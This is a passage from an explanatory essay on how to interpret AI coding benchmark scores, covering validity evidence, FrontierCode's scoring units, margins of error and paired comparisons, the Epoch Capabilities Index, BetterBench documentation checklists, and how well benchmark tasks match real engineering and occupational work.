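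Jiang and colleagues have started a public collection called OpenEval, with more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over 8 million scored responses. Publishing items can make contamination easier, but they argue that secrecy would widen the gap between companies that hold the data and everyone else, and that open results help outsiders detect contamination. As a compromise, maintainers of private coding benchmarks could publish whether each model passed or failed each numbered item, without publishing the items. Outsiders could then calculate item discrimination, though they couldn't find out why an item produced odd results.

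### Misleading disagreement and misleading agreement

Low correlations don't always mean a benchmark is faulty. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, which need not rise and fall together. The total is useful because each sign matters to the baby's health. "Safety" may be similar, since protecting personal data and refusing to help with weapons are both desirable even if the same models don't do both. Software maintenance could also combine separate parts, such as fixing bugs, upgrading libraries and simplifying old code. A developer who defines the construct this way should say so, and should probably report a score for each part.

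High correlations can be just as misleading. A model that has memorised many open-source fixes would do well on both SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, so the two rankings would agree and look like convergent evidence of coding skill. Comparing either benchmark with DeepSWE, whose tasks have no public solution to copy, would be more informative because the two are less likely to share faults.

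Psychologists can often compare a new test with an established one. Desai and colleagues point out that few AI benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated, so they compare each benchmark with a group of related ones. This is safer than comparing it with a single benchmark, but if most of the group share a weakness, a sound benchmark will look out of place.

### Hardt on rankings and absolute scores

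The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks that benchmarks can support reliable conclusions about how models rank, but not about their exact scores. In the Quanta Magazine interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts much of the case against them, and warns in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that competition encourages gaming and that researchers may build models that exploit quirks in the test data. The resulting scores misrepresent what models can do, especially in comparisons with humans, and for many reasons may not transfer to the real world.

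Hardt nevertheless finds that rankings hold up surprisingly well. His main example in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* is ImageNet, whose ranking of models carries over to many other sets of images. Researchers built a dataset, ImageNot, from messy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as they could, apart from its size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Accuracy figures, by contrast, don't carry over even between similar datasets, so Hardt calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, acknowledges that it is less clear why benchmarks should produce reliable rankings after such heavy reuse.

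Grading errors fit this view. Errors that affect every model equally shrink the gaps between scores, as in the SWE-Bench Pro calculation, but normally don't change the models' ranking. Errors that favour particular models can also change the ranking.

The ImageNot result may not extend to today's language models. The researchers trained every design on the same data, so they were comparing designs. Companies train their models on different data, some of which may include the test. Desai and colleagues' safety benchmarks also show that rankings don't always carry over, even between benchmarks with the same label.

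When rankings carry over from one benchmark to another, they provide less evidence about specific abilities. If a model that leads on one benchmark leads on nearly all of them, a buyer can be fairly confident that it is a strong model, but its lead on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence about its reasoning in particular. Desai and colleagues found the same lack of discriminant evidence between knowledge and reasoning.

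Whether a ranking is enough depends on the decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka contrast ImageNet, which researchers use to measure engineering progress, with WeatherBench, which they use to evaluate forecasts that may inform policy. A ranking can show progress, but an official deciding whether to evacuate a town also needs to know how far off the best forecast is likely to be. Similarly, a ranking can help an engineering team choose between two coding models, but not determine whether the better one makes too many mistakes to work on its payment system.

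## Making the score readable: units, error bars and comparisons

A team deciding whether a model can work on its payment system needs to know what the model's benchmark score means as well as where the model ranks. A score of 70% could be the share of tasks the model solved on its first try or the share it solved at least once in ten tries, and it could come from 50 tasks or 5,000.

| Detail | Why a reader needs it |
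| --- | --- |
| Unit | The score may be a share of tasks solved or an average of partial marks |
| Best attainable score | Faulty items can keep even a perfect model below 100% |
| Human baseline, and who set it | 60% is impressive if experts score 50% and poor if they score 95% |
| Harness | Better tools can raise the score of an unchanged model |
| Attempts allowed | One success in ten tries is easier than success on the first |
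| Cost | A few extra points may cost several times as much |
| Uncertainty | A small lead may be luck |
| Results by type of task | An average can hide a weakness in the work the reader cares about |

### How 13.4% became 86.6%

FrontierCode, the benchmark of whether a change is fit to merge, shows how easily people misread a unit. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells automated checks of AI-written code, ran the headline "86.6% of AI PRs Fail the Merge Bar". (PRs are pull requests.)

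Hyrax subtracted the score from 100%, which would be correct if the score were the share of changes that passed. FrontierCode reports that share separately, as the pass rate. The grader checks each change against a list of weighted criteria. Some are blockers, such as correct behaviour, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. Others cover qualities like readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it passes and earns the weight of every criterion it meets.

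Suppose a task has three blockers worth 20 points each and two other criteria worth 30 and 10. A change that meets the blockers and the 10-point criterion scores 70%. A change that misses one blocker and meets everything else would have 80 points, but it scores zero. Over many attempts,

average score = pass rate × average score of the changes that passed

Digital Applied (2026), which credits its figures to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), gives Opus 4.8 a pass rate of 14.5% on the same tasks, so 85.5% of its changes failed. Those that passed earned 13.4/14.5, or about 92%, of the available marks. The misreading adds only about one point here because so few changes passed, but it matters more on easier tasks. For Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set of 150, Cognition (2026) reported a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6%, so the same subtraction would overstate the failures by nearly four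 points.

More seriously, the headline omits which tasks the model attempted. The 13.4% covers only the 50 hardest. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the hardest 100, which include those 50, and 51.8% on all 150. If the same settings produced all three figures, it averaged (100 × 34.3 − 50 × 13.4)/50 ≈ 55% on the middle 50 tasks and (150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3)/50 ≈ 87% on the easiest 50. Hyrax's article explains the three sets, but someone who sees only the headline would think AI-written changes nearly always fail.

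Scores from different versions of FrontierCode are not comparable either. Cognition published results for eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0, including these:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The same models score lower on the new version because its tasks need larger changes and have 43% more blockers, each of which is another chance to score zero. If a model meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently, it passes 0.95^10 = 60% of tasks with ten blockers and 0.95^14 = 49% of tasks with fourteen. A model that meets each one 90% of the time falls from 35% to 23%, a much larger proportional loss. This may partly explain why the weaker models fell furthest. No fixed correction can convert one version's scores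 into the other's, and the models' order also changed, with SWE-2 dropping from third of the eight to sixth.

### Ceilings and human baselines

To interpret a percentage, readers also need to know the highest achievable score and the score that guessing would earn. The 82 flawed items in SWE-bench Verified could in principle limit a perfect model to 83.6%. Guessing scores practically nothing on coding benchmarks but 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model that scores 40% on such a test has covered only (40 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 20% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score.

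A human baseline is harder to establish, because people's scores depend on their experience, the time they have and what they may look up. SWE-bench has a misleading built-in human baseline of 100%, because every human-written gold patch passes. They all pass because Jimenez and colleagues kept only issues that somebody had already fixed. An engineer who had never seen Django and had one afternoon would do much worse. A useful baseline would require engineers of stated experience to attempt the same items with the same information, and the developers to publish how many took part and how long they had.

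FrontierCode could also grade the changes that projects originally merged, using the criteria it uses for models, to show how real merged work scores. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the original change, and reviewers often found edge cases that the original had missed. If the original changes averaged 60%, readers would judge a model's 45% quite differently.

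### Harness, effort and cost

Many models' scores on SWE-bench Verified jumped when Epoch AI upgraded its test set-up, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). A reader comparing an old score with a new one could easily have credited the model with the improvement.

Even scores on the same leaderboard may come from different harnesses. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, the benchmark runs models through several, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so its leaderboard compares combinations of model and harness. That suits a buyer who would use the same combination, but a claim about the models alone needs a common harness, as in DeepSWE. A common harness can still favour models that work well with it, so the best evidence would be results from both a common harness and different ones.

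Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available level, averaged the five results and reported the highest average. This shows what a model can do with a tuned setting, but picking the highest of several noisy averages slightly overstates the score. If four levels were equally good and each average had a standard error of 2 points, the highest would be about 2 points too high on average.

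More reasoning usually costs more. For FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition publishes the average cost of an attempt at list prices next to the score and marks the Pareto frontier, the models for which no other model is both cheaper and better. A reader can divide cost by pass rate to get the price of a passing change. A model that costs $6 an attempt and passes 45% of the time costs about $13 per passing change, while one that costs $2 and passes 25% of the time costs $8. These figures leave out the work of finding the failed attempts, and the cheaper model produces three for every success.

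### How much of a lead is luck?

If a model solves a proportion p of n independent items, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 1.8 points. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so the score is 80% ± 3.5 points. A score of 70% on 113 items, the size of DeepSWE, has a standard error of 4.3 points and a margin of 8.4 points.

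On a test of that size, 56% and 54% are about 63 and 61 solved tasks. Each score has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the difference between two scores from separate samples has a standard error of √(4.7² + 4.7²) = 6.6 points. A 2-point lead is far too small to show a real difference.

Some leaderboards print margins of error. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark for AI agents, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives Gemini 3.5 Flash 49.6% ± 3.9, Claude Fable 5 45.0% ± 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 42.5% ± 4.0. If these are 95% margins, the margin for the difference between Gemini and Fable 5 is √(3.9² + 4.1²) = 5.7 points. That is more than the 4.6 points between them, so first and second place could easily be reversed.

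People often check whether the two scores' ranges overlap, but that test is too strict. Gemini's and Opus 4.8's ranges overlap because Gemini's goes down to 45.7% and Opus 4.8's goes up to 46.5%. But the scores are 7.1 points apart and the margin of error for that difference is 5.6 points, so Gemini's lead is probably real.

**Paired comparison.** These calculations treat the two models as if they had taken different tests. Usually they attempt the same items, and an unlucky set of items hurts both. A paired comparison uses only the items on which they disagree. If model A alone solves b items and model B alone solves c, then

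difference = (b − c)/n

SE of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose A solves 400 of 500 items and B solves 385. If we treat the results as separate samples, A leads by 3 points with a margin of error of 5.1 points. If we pair the results by item, and A alone solves 30 items while B alone solves 15, the margin is only 2.6 points and the lead looks real. If A alone solves 70 and B alone solves 55, the paired margin is 4.4 points and the lead may be luck. The two leaderboard scores are the same in both cases, which is another reason to publish results for every item. Pairing wouldn't make the comparison of 56% with 54% conclusive, however, because even if the first model solved everything the second did plus two more tasks, the difference could be chance.

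Reuel and colleagues relay advice that a benchmark should reliably detect a 1% improvement. For two models scoring around 80%, just reducing the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores to one point takes about 12,300 items each if they answer different items. If they answer the same items and disagree on a tenth of them, it takes about 3,800. Few coding benchmarks have close to that many items.

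**Clustered items.** A simple formula estimates how much information a benchmark loses when many of its items come from the same project. If it has m items from each project, then

effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 if results within a project are no more alike than results from different projects and 1 if they are identical. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items from 12 projects, or about 42 per project. With an ICC of 0.05 and assuming equal-sized projects, it would be only as informative as 165 independent items, and the standard error of an 80% score would rise from 1.8 points to 3.1. DeepSWE's 113 tasks come from 91 projects, so the same ICC would still leave the equivalent of about 112 independent tasks. DeepSWE's smaller size is therefore less of a disadvantage for conclusions about other projects than the task counts suggest.

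### These items, or others like them?

The right margin of error also depends on what the score is meant to measure. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar items. The two estimates may be almost identical, but generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the benchmark might happen to contain unusually easy or hard items.

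Repeated runs make the difference visible. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving item i. Let B be the variance of these chances between items, and let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how inconsistent the model is on a single item. With n items and r runs of each,

SE for benchmark accuracy = √(W/(nr))

SE for generalized accuracy = √(B/n + W/(nr))

More runs shrink W's contribution towards zero, but only more items reduce B's. Three invented models that all average 80% on 500 items, with five runs of each item, show how much an average can hide:

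| Model | SE, these items | SE, similar items | Solves an item at least once in 5 | Solves it all 5 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always solves 80% of items, never the rest | 0 | 1.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Always solves 60% of items, solves the rest half the time | 0.6 | 1.3 | 98.8% | 61.3% |
| Has an 80% chance on every item | 0.8 | 0.8 | almost 100% | 32.8% |

The standard errors are in percentage points. For a single item, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k, and the chance of succeeding every time is pᵢ^k. Both have to be averaged over the items, so putting the overall 80% into the formulas gives the right answer only for the model in the last row.

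"At least once" is a reasonable measure if something, such as a trusted test suite, can identify the successful attempt. A team that wants an agent to upgrade a library every week without supervision should look at the last column. Two of these models would be worse for that job than their 80% score suggests, and one of them fails at least one of its five tries in two cases out of three.

Real results vary in the same way. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work by Keller and colleagues, describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. In one, models solve word problems about small tables of data, and in the other, they judge whether logical arguments are valid. Some table problems were much harder than others, while the logic questions varied less in difficulty. But the models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic question.

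NIST also found that the simple method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave margins that were too wide for benchmark accuracy on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The method was valid for generalized accuracy, though repeated runs could narrow the margin. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark's own questions while the evidence is too weak to show that they differ on similar ones.

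Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a standard technique in other fields. In a simple version,

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ + uᵢ

P is the chance that the model solves item i, θ is its ability, and uᵢ is how easy the item is compared with the average. This is close to the Rasch model, except that it treats the uᵢ as draws from a single bell-shaped distribution. With this assumption, the estimate for each item also uses data from the other items, which usually gives narrower margins of error. If the assumption is badly wrong, the margins may be wrong too, although the method includes some ways to check.

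The difficulty estimates are useful in their own right. Across 22 models, GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The labels may be poor, or different questions may be hard for models and for people. In the second case, a model that matches the experts' average score could still fail questions that experts find easy.

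Repeated runs can make a small benchmark look larger than it is. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes 34 long tasks, such as rewriting the program git in another language, with five runs of up to 20 hours each. That could take 3,400 hours per model, but it still covers only 34 tasks. If a model's average score on each task had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the standard error in estimating its score on similar tasks would be at least 30/√34 = 5.1 points, however many times the model attempted each one.

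No margin of this kind covers faulty tests, contamination or a poor choice of tasks.

### Averages and single indices

An overall score depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. Suppose a benchmark is 80% bug fixes and 20% refactoring. Model A solves 90% of the bug fixes and 30% of the refactoring tasks, while model B solves 75% and 65%. A wins on the benchmark, 78% to 73%, but B would win by 69% to 54% for a team whose work is 40% bug fixes and 60% refactoring. The team could work this out only if the developers published separate scores for the two types of task. It should also check the margins of error. If the benchmark has 500 items, only 100 are refactoring tasks, and a score of 30% on those has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

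The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes further and combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI estimates each model's general capability, C, from its scores, and fits a curve for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. The data determine both, so hard benchmarks count for more without anyone choosing their weights. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

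The ECI can place models from different years on one scale, even if every benchmark is too easy for the newer models or too hard for the older ones. A 10-point gain is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. This makes the index a sensible tool for judging whether progress is speeding up, which a single benchmark can rarely show for long.

A score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is hard to translate into performance on tasks. On an invented benchmark with difficulty D = 150 and slope a = 0.1, a rise in ECI from 150 to 155 lifts the expected score from 50% to 62%, but a rise from 170 to 175 lifts it only from 88% to 92%. Epoch AI publishes the curves needed to do this conversion for real benchmarks, but the result is the expected score of a typical model with that ECI. A specialised coding model may have a low ECI and still be excellent at its job. Epoch AI's separate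 indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity help with this problem. Epoch AI also warns that developers can inflate a model's ECI by optimising for particular benchmarks.

The index also assumes that a single ability explains most of the scores. Desai and colleagues' data give this some support for knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but Kearns found three large factors where a simpler analysis had found one. An engineering manager could reasonably use the ECI to decide which four or five models to try. Even a small benchmark of similar work would be more useful for deciding what work to give them.

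### Do checklists measure quality or documentation?

In BetterBench (2024), Reuel and colleagues checked whether developers provide the details readers need to interpret a benchmark's score. They drew on a literature review and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers to write 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. The design criteria include a description of how to interpret the score, the metric's floor and ceiling, and the scores of people and of random guessing.

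Reuel and colleagues applied the criteria to 24 benchmarks, 16 for foundation models (large general-purpose models) and eight for other AI systems. At least two of the researchers independently reviewed each benchmark's papers, website and code, then agreed on a final score. Each criterion was worth 15 points if fully met, 10 if partly met, 5 if mentioned but not met and 0 if not addressed. They averaged the points within each stage and considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

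Reuel and colleagues found large differences in quality, with significant problems even in commonly used benchmarks. Most of the 24 benchmarks did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. Developers can fix such omissions, so the scores describe the benchmarks only as they were in 2024. Reuel and colleagues set up a website where developers could add benchmarks and correct scores.

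The points system rewards documentation. A developer gets a third of the marks for mentioning a requirement without meeting it, and none for not mentioning it. Averaging also lets minor strengths offset serious faults. Reporting statistical significance and stating a licence are both documentation criteria that can add the same number of points. FrontierCode uses blockers to prevent this, and a checklist for benchmarks could too. An obvious blocker would be a grader that rejects many correct answers.

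Some of the most important qualities of a benchmark are hard to put on a checklist. Reuel and colleagues left out resistance to gaming and the ability to detect small improvements because these depend on context or are hard for outsiders to verify. They did include expert involvement and validated automatic grading. SWE-bench Verified had public items, working code and three expert reviews of each item, so it could have done well on many of the criteria, but engineers found the flaws in its tests only when they read the items and the models' failed attempts.

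Reuel and colleagues define a high-quality benchmark as one that is interpretable, usable, and clear about its purpose and scope. Their checklist is a fair test of those qualities but weaker evidence that a benchmark's scores are right. Documentation is useful beyond the points it earns on the checklist, because an outsider can't audit a benchmark without the items, the code and an account of how the developers made it. A low BetterBench score is a good reason to distrust a benchmark's results, while a high score means that someone could check them.

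### How practitioners use scores

In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 researchers, policy analysts and product developers in the United States about how they use benchmarks at work (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). They found participants through their own networks, social media and recommendations from other participants, so the interviews can show how some practitioners reason but not how common each view is.

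The participants were comfortable using scores to compare models, but disagreed about whether a better score was enough to base a decision on. Academic researchers generally thought public benchmarks were a suitable way to measure progress. People in product and policy work often found them inadequate for substantive decisions, sometimes even when their own organisation had built the benchmark for a specific task. They complained that many benchmarks had unclear goals and that the tasks did not reflect real use.

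Scores influenced decisions to reject a model more than decisions to adopt one, and a high score did not guarantee deployment. This is sensible if the benchmark tests an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for the job. A model that can't fix a small, well-described bug is unlikely to manage a vague request in a large codebase, and even one that can may fail. But a low score is a poor reason to reject a model if it comes from a poor harness or from tests that reject good patches, so a team should check a few of the failures first.

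Many participants' organisations built their own evaluations or used other methods to fill the gap. Cognition seems to do the same, even though it has FrontierCode. According to Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, who worked on that benchmark, has tried nearly every Claude model inside the company's own coding agent. Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which met the expectations that their measured accuracy had created. The accuracy figures had looked trustworthy because experts had labelled the data behind them, but they did not show how the tools would perform in the hospital's daily work.

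## Checking that the tasks resemble the work of the field

Before running any models, a hospital or an engineering team can check how closely a benchmark resembles its daily work. The check requires a list of the benchmark's items and a description of the work from a source other than the benchmark.

1. Name the workers and the period. "Software engineers" is too broad, since people who maintain a bank's payment system and people who build phone games do different things.
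2. Describe their work from an independent source, such as a government job analysis, logs of what people did, or interviews.
3. Sort the work into types, and fix the definitions before looking at the benchmark.
4. Have two people assign each item to a type, and check how often they agree.
5. Count the gaps, by working time if possible. Some types of work will have no items, and some items may match no work.
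6. Where work and items do match, compare the conditions: instructions, tools, background information, time and standards of quality.

Suppose a payments team works 400 hours in a month: 100 on bug fixes, 60 on new features, 80 on code review, 60 on investigating alerts, 60 on upgrading libraries and 40 on planning. A benchmark of 90 bug fixes and 10 new features covers only the first two kinds of work, which take 160 hours, or 40% of the total. The overlap can be smaller still if the benchmark's tasks are done under different conditions. If the team spends half its bug-fixing time reproducing faults that users described badly, and the benchmark's bug reports are all clear, the benchmark matches about 110 hours of the team's work.

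No description of the work is complete. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists the tasks in each job and is a common starting point. But according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026), Stanford researchers who interviewed workers in six occupations found 79 tasks that O\*NET lacks. Their lists matched only 75% of O\*NET's tasks, so interviews miss tasks too. Logs show what people did, but logs of AI use contain only the work that people chose to hand over, so they omit database migrations by a developer who never trusts an agent with them.

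### What developers ask coding agents to do

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, carried out most of this procedure for software. They work at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and analysed 4,782 sessions in which engineers used a coding agent in their everyday work. A language model sorted about 14,000 of the engineers' messages into 16 types, then used the same definitions to sort the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. For SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a similar count by Amazon.

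| Type of work | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Engineers' messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fixes | 87% | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| New features | 9% | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Everything else | 4% | 6.2% | 55.2% |

In SWE-bench Verified, "everything else" is refactoring. In the JetBrains sessions, it also includes planning, code review, running commands, questions about the code, and debugging (finding the cause of a failure without fixing it). Long-term maintenance is hard to observe in either benchmark because an item ends when the patch passes its tests, and nobody has to change the code later.

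The columns are only roughly comparable. A feature may take an hour and a question ten seconds, so 55% of messages could be a much smaller share of the work. The labels are also uncertain. On a sample of 100 sessions, three language models agreed on an average of 76% of labels, and Slinko and colleagues had no set of human labels to check them against. Still, errors on that scale seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 94% and 45% for fixes and features combined.

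The gap exists because tests can grade a fix or a feature automatically. Slinko and colleagues say it is unclear how to grade a plan or a code review this way. They recommend reporting that the benchmark does not cover such work instead of adding items that nobody can grade properly.

They also reduce the comparison to a number. Let P be the distribution of some feature in practice, Q its distribution in the benchmark, and M = (P + Q)/2 the average of the two. Then

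JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

S = 1 − JSD(P, Q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Slinko and colleagues calculate a similarity score, S, for session length, the types of work and the order in which those types occur. Their overall score is 100 times the geometric mean of the three, (S₁S₂S₃)^(1/3), so a complete mismatch on any one gives zero. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks scored zero because each arrives in a single message, while the sessions they were compared with had at least three. Splitting each task into three messages raised the score to 59.6, and adding questions about the code raised it to 77.8.

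Such a score can make a benchmark look more representative than it is. Suppose fixes and features make up 45% of messages in practice and 94% of a benchmark, with everything else grouped together. S is then 0.77, which sounds like a good match, although over half the messages in practice are of kinds that make up only 6% of the benchmark. Slinko and colleagues sensibly ask developers to publish the distributions too.

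The experiment also tested the effect of splitting the instructions across several messages. With the same 700 tasks and final tests, splitting them roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but had no consistent effect on how many tasks they solved. A team that used only the single-message version could therefore get a fair estimate of the success rate but underestimate the cost by about half. This was a pilot with four models and three runs of each condition. Its messages were also fixed in advance, so the simulated user never objected to what the agent had just done.

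A benchmark that matched the work of JetBrains users might not match the work of other users. Three public collections of coding sessions had noticeably different mixes of work, and running commands dominated one of them. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no coding benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark developers should state which users they have in mind and when the measurements were made.

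### Twelve projects and mostly small fixes

Items of the right type can still be unusually easy or familiar. Brand and Denain report that nearly half of SWE-bench Verified's 500 items come from Django, and that over 80% come from the five largest of the benchmark's 12 Python projects. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

The engineers who reviewed the items also estimated how long each fix would take somebody who knew the code. They put 39% under 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. They expected only three of the 500 to take over four hours. These estimates may be low, because when the research group METR had engineers attempt four of the "under 15 minutes" items, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though they may not have known the projects well. The number of changed lines still suggests that the jobs are small. It averages 5 for fixes estimated at under 15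 minutes and 14 for those estimated at 15 minutes to an hour.

Brand and Denain trace this to how the developers chose items. The developers kept only merged changes that also altered the tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. Expert reviewers later removed issues with unclear descriptions, though an engineer could have resolved some of them by learning more about the project. Both filters make grading more reliable but leave the items less typical of an engineer's usual work.

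Some issues suggest a fix. Other researchers have called this a leak, but Brand and Denain disagree, because many open-source projects ask for suggested fixes in their bug report forms. Such issues are realistic for maintainers of those projects, but less so for a company whose bug reports come from customers who have never seen the code.

### Instructions nobody would write

In his conference talk *Benchmarks*, Khial (2026) reported that SWE-Bench Pro's instructions average 481 words. He showed one benchmark prompt to three of his company's engineers, who all said they would never write one like it. So small a sample is weak evidence, and Khial's company, G2i, builds benchmark tasks of its own. But the first message in the JetBrains sessions averaged only 31 words, about a fifteenth the length of SWE-Bench Pro's instructions.

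The difference looks much smaller in *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), which took real requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, and found an average length of 1,427 characters. Four coding benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, had averages between 1,672 and 2,776. Part of the disagreement probably comes from filtering, since *RealSWE* kept only 718 opening requests that described a software task, while the JetBrains average also includes greetings and quick questions. A few users who paste in long error messages could also raise an average a lot.

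The real requests and the benchmark items differ more clearly in content than in length. Kim and colleagues sorted the content of each into categories such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug. Of the real requests, 88% described the problem and included little or nothing else, compared with only 7% of the items in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

To see whether this affects scores, they had a language model rewrite the issues in 381 items from the two benchmarks in a casual style, keeping only what a typical user would include. The gold patches stayed the same. Seven models solved between 4.0 and 8.0 percentage points fewer of the items, with an average drop of 6.4. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but the models ranked second to fourth had been within about a point of each other on the original wording.

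Kim and colleagues also added the categories back one at a time. Stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, and explaining the reason for a new feature raised success by up to 7 points. Steps to reproduce the bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference, and casual wording had only small effects that varied by model. A benchmark developer could therefore cut a lot of text from many issues without making them harder, but removing the statement of the desired behaviour would change the task.

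The 6.4-point drop may overstate the problem for real users. The tests can depend on details that the shorter request leaves out, so a model may fail because it implemented a different reasonable behaviour. A real user would notice this and correct it in a second message. Realistic instructions are therefore harder to combine with strict automatic tests, since some good patches already fail such tests even when the issue is long and detailed.

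### Mapping benchmarks onto occupations

The same kind of comparison can cover a whole economy. In October 2026 Mercor published a map of 29 benchmarks onto 923 US occupations and the 18,797 tasks that O\*NET lists for them. For Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, a language model tagged every benchmark prompt with all the occupational tasks it seemed to match. An occupational task counts as covered if it has at least five prompts. The result depends heavily on what one counts:

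| Unit | Covered | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job families with at least one covered occupation | 16 of 22 | 73% |
| Occupations with at least one covered task | 208 of 923 | 23% |
| Tasks with at least five prompts | 924 of 18,797 | 5% |
| Working hours spent on covered tasks | | about 10% |

The second row uses a low threshold for coverage. Lawyers have 22 tasks in the database, from drafting contracts to supervising legal assistants, and five prompts about any one of them would be enough for the whole occupation to count. Computing and mathematics has the highest share of occupations that qualify, at 29 of 36, while only 12 of 89 qualify among healthcare practitioners. Better-paid occupations also get more coverage. The benchmarks have many prompts for lawyers' work and hardly any for the work of legal secretaries or court clerks, whose tasks are about as exposed to AI.

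Mercor acknowledges that its list of benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. It excluded benchmarks that current models have nearly solved and capped the number for each job family, so software engineering in particular has more coverage than the map shows. The 10% is also a share of total working hours, which include physical work that no software agent could attempt.

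Mercor has a commercial interest in the gaps because it sells evaluations and training data to AI laboratories and other companies. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Foody, announced $750 million in new funding to expand that business and wrote that Mercor wants every job to have its own agents. Mercor also let its own APEX benchmarks qualify by counting private prompts, which only Mercor can see, while other benchmarks needed at least 25 public tasks. Human experts checked the model's tags only on the APEX benchmarks.

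An academic study by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, supports the general picture. It mapped a sample from 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks, using a method that Mercor later followed, and reports that the benchmarks together cover 56.5% of work domains. That figure seems to count whole job families, since O\*NET has 23 of them and 13 out of 23 is 56.5%, which may be why it is so much higher than Mercor's 5% or 23%. By that count, SWE-bench covers three families, and GDPval, a benchmark of office work from 44 occupations, covers eleven.

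The examples are spread very unevenly across fields. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the research, reports 8,622 examples in computing and mathematical jobs, which employ only 7.6% of American workers. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues classify 88% and 70% of the work in those fields as digital. They suspect that developers choose tasks that are easy to specify and verify. The examples rarely involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

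SWE-bench has no reason to include management, so leaving it out is not a fault. The maps are still useful to people in neglected occupations, who can see that no public score measures much of their work. A tag is also weak evidence of realism. A prompt tagged as concerning contracts, for instance, may leave out most of what makes drafting a contract difficult, as Wang and colleagues point out.

### Engineering outside software

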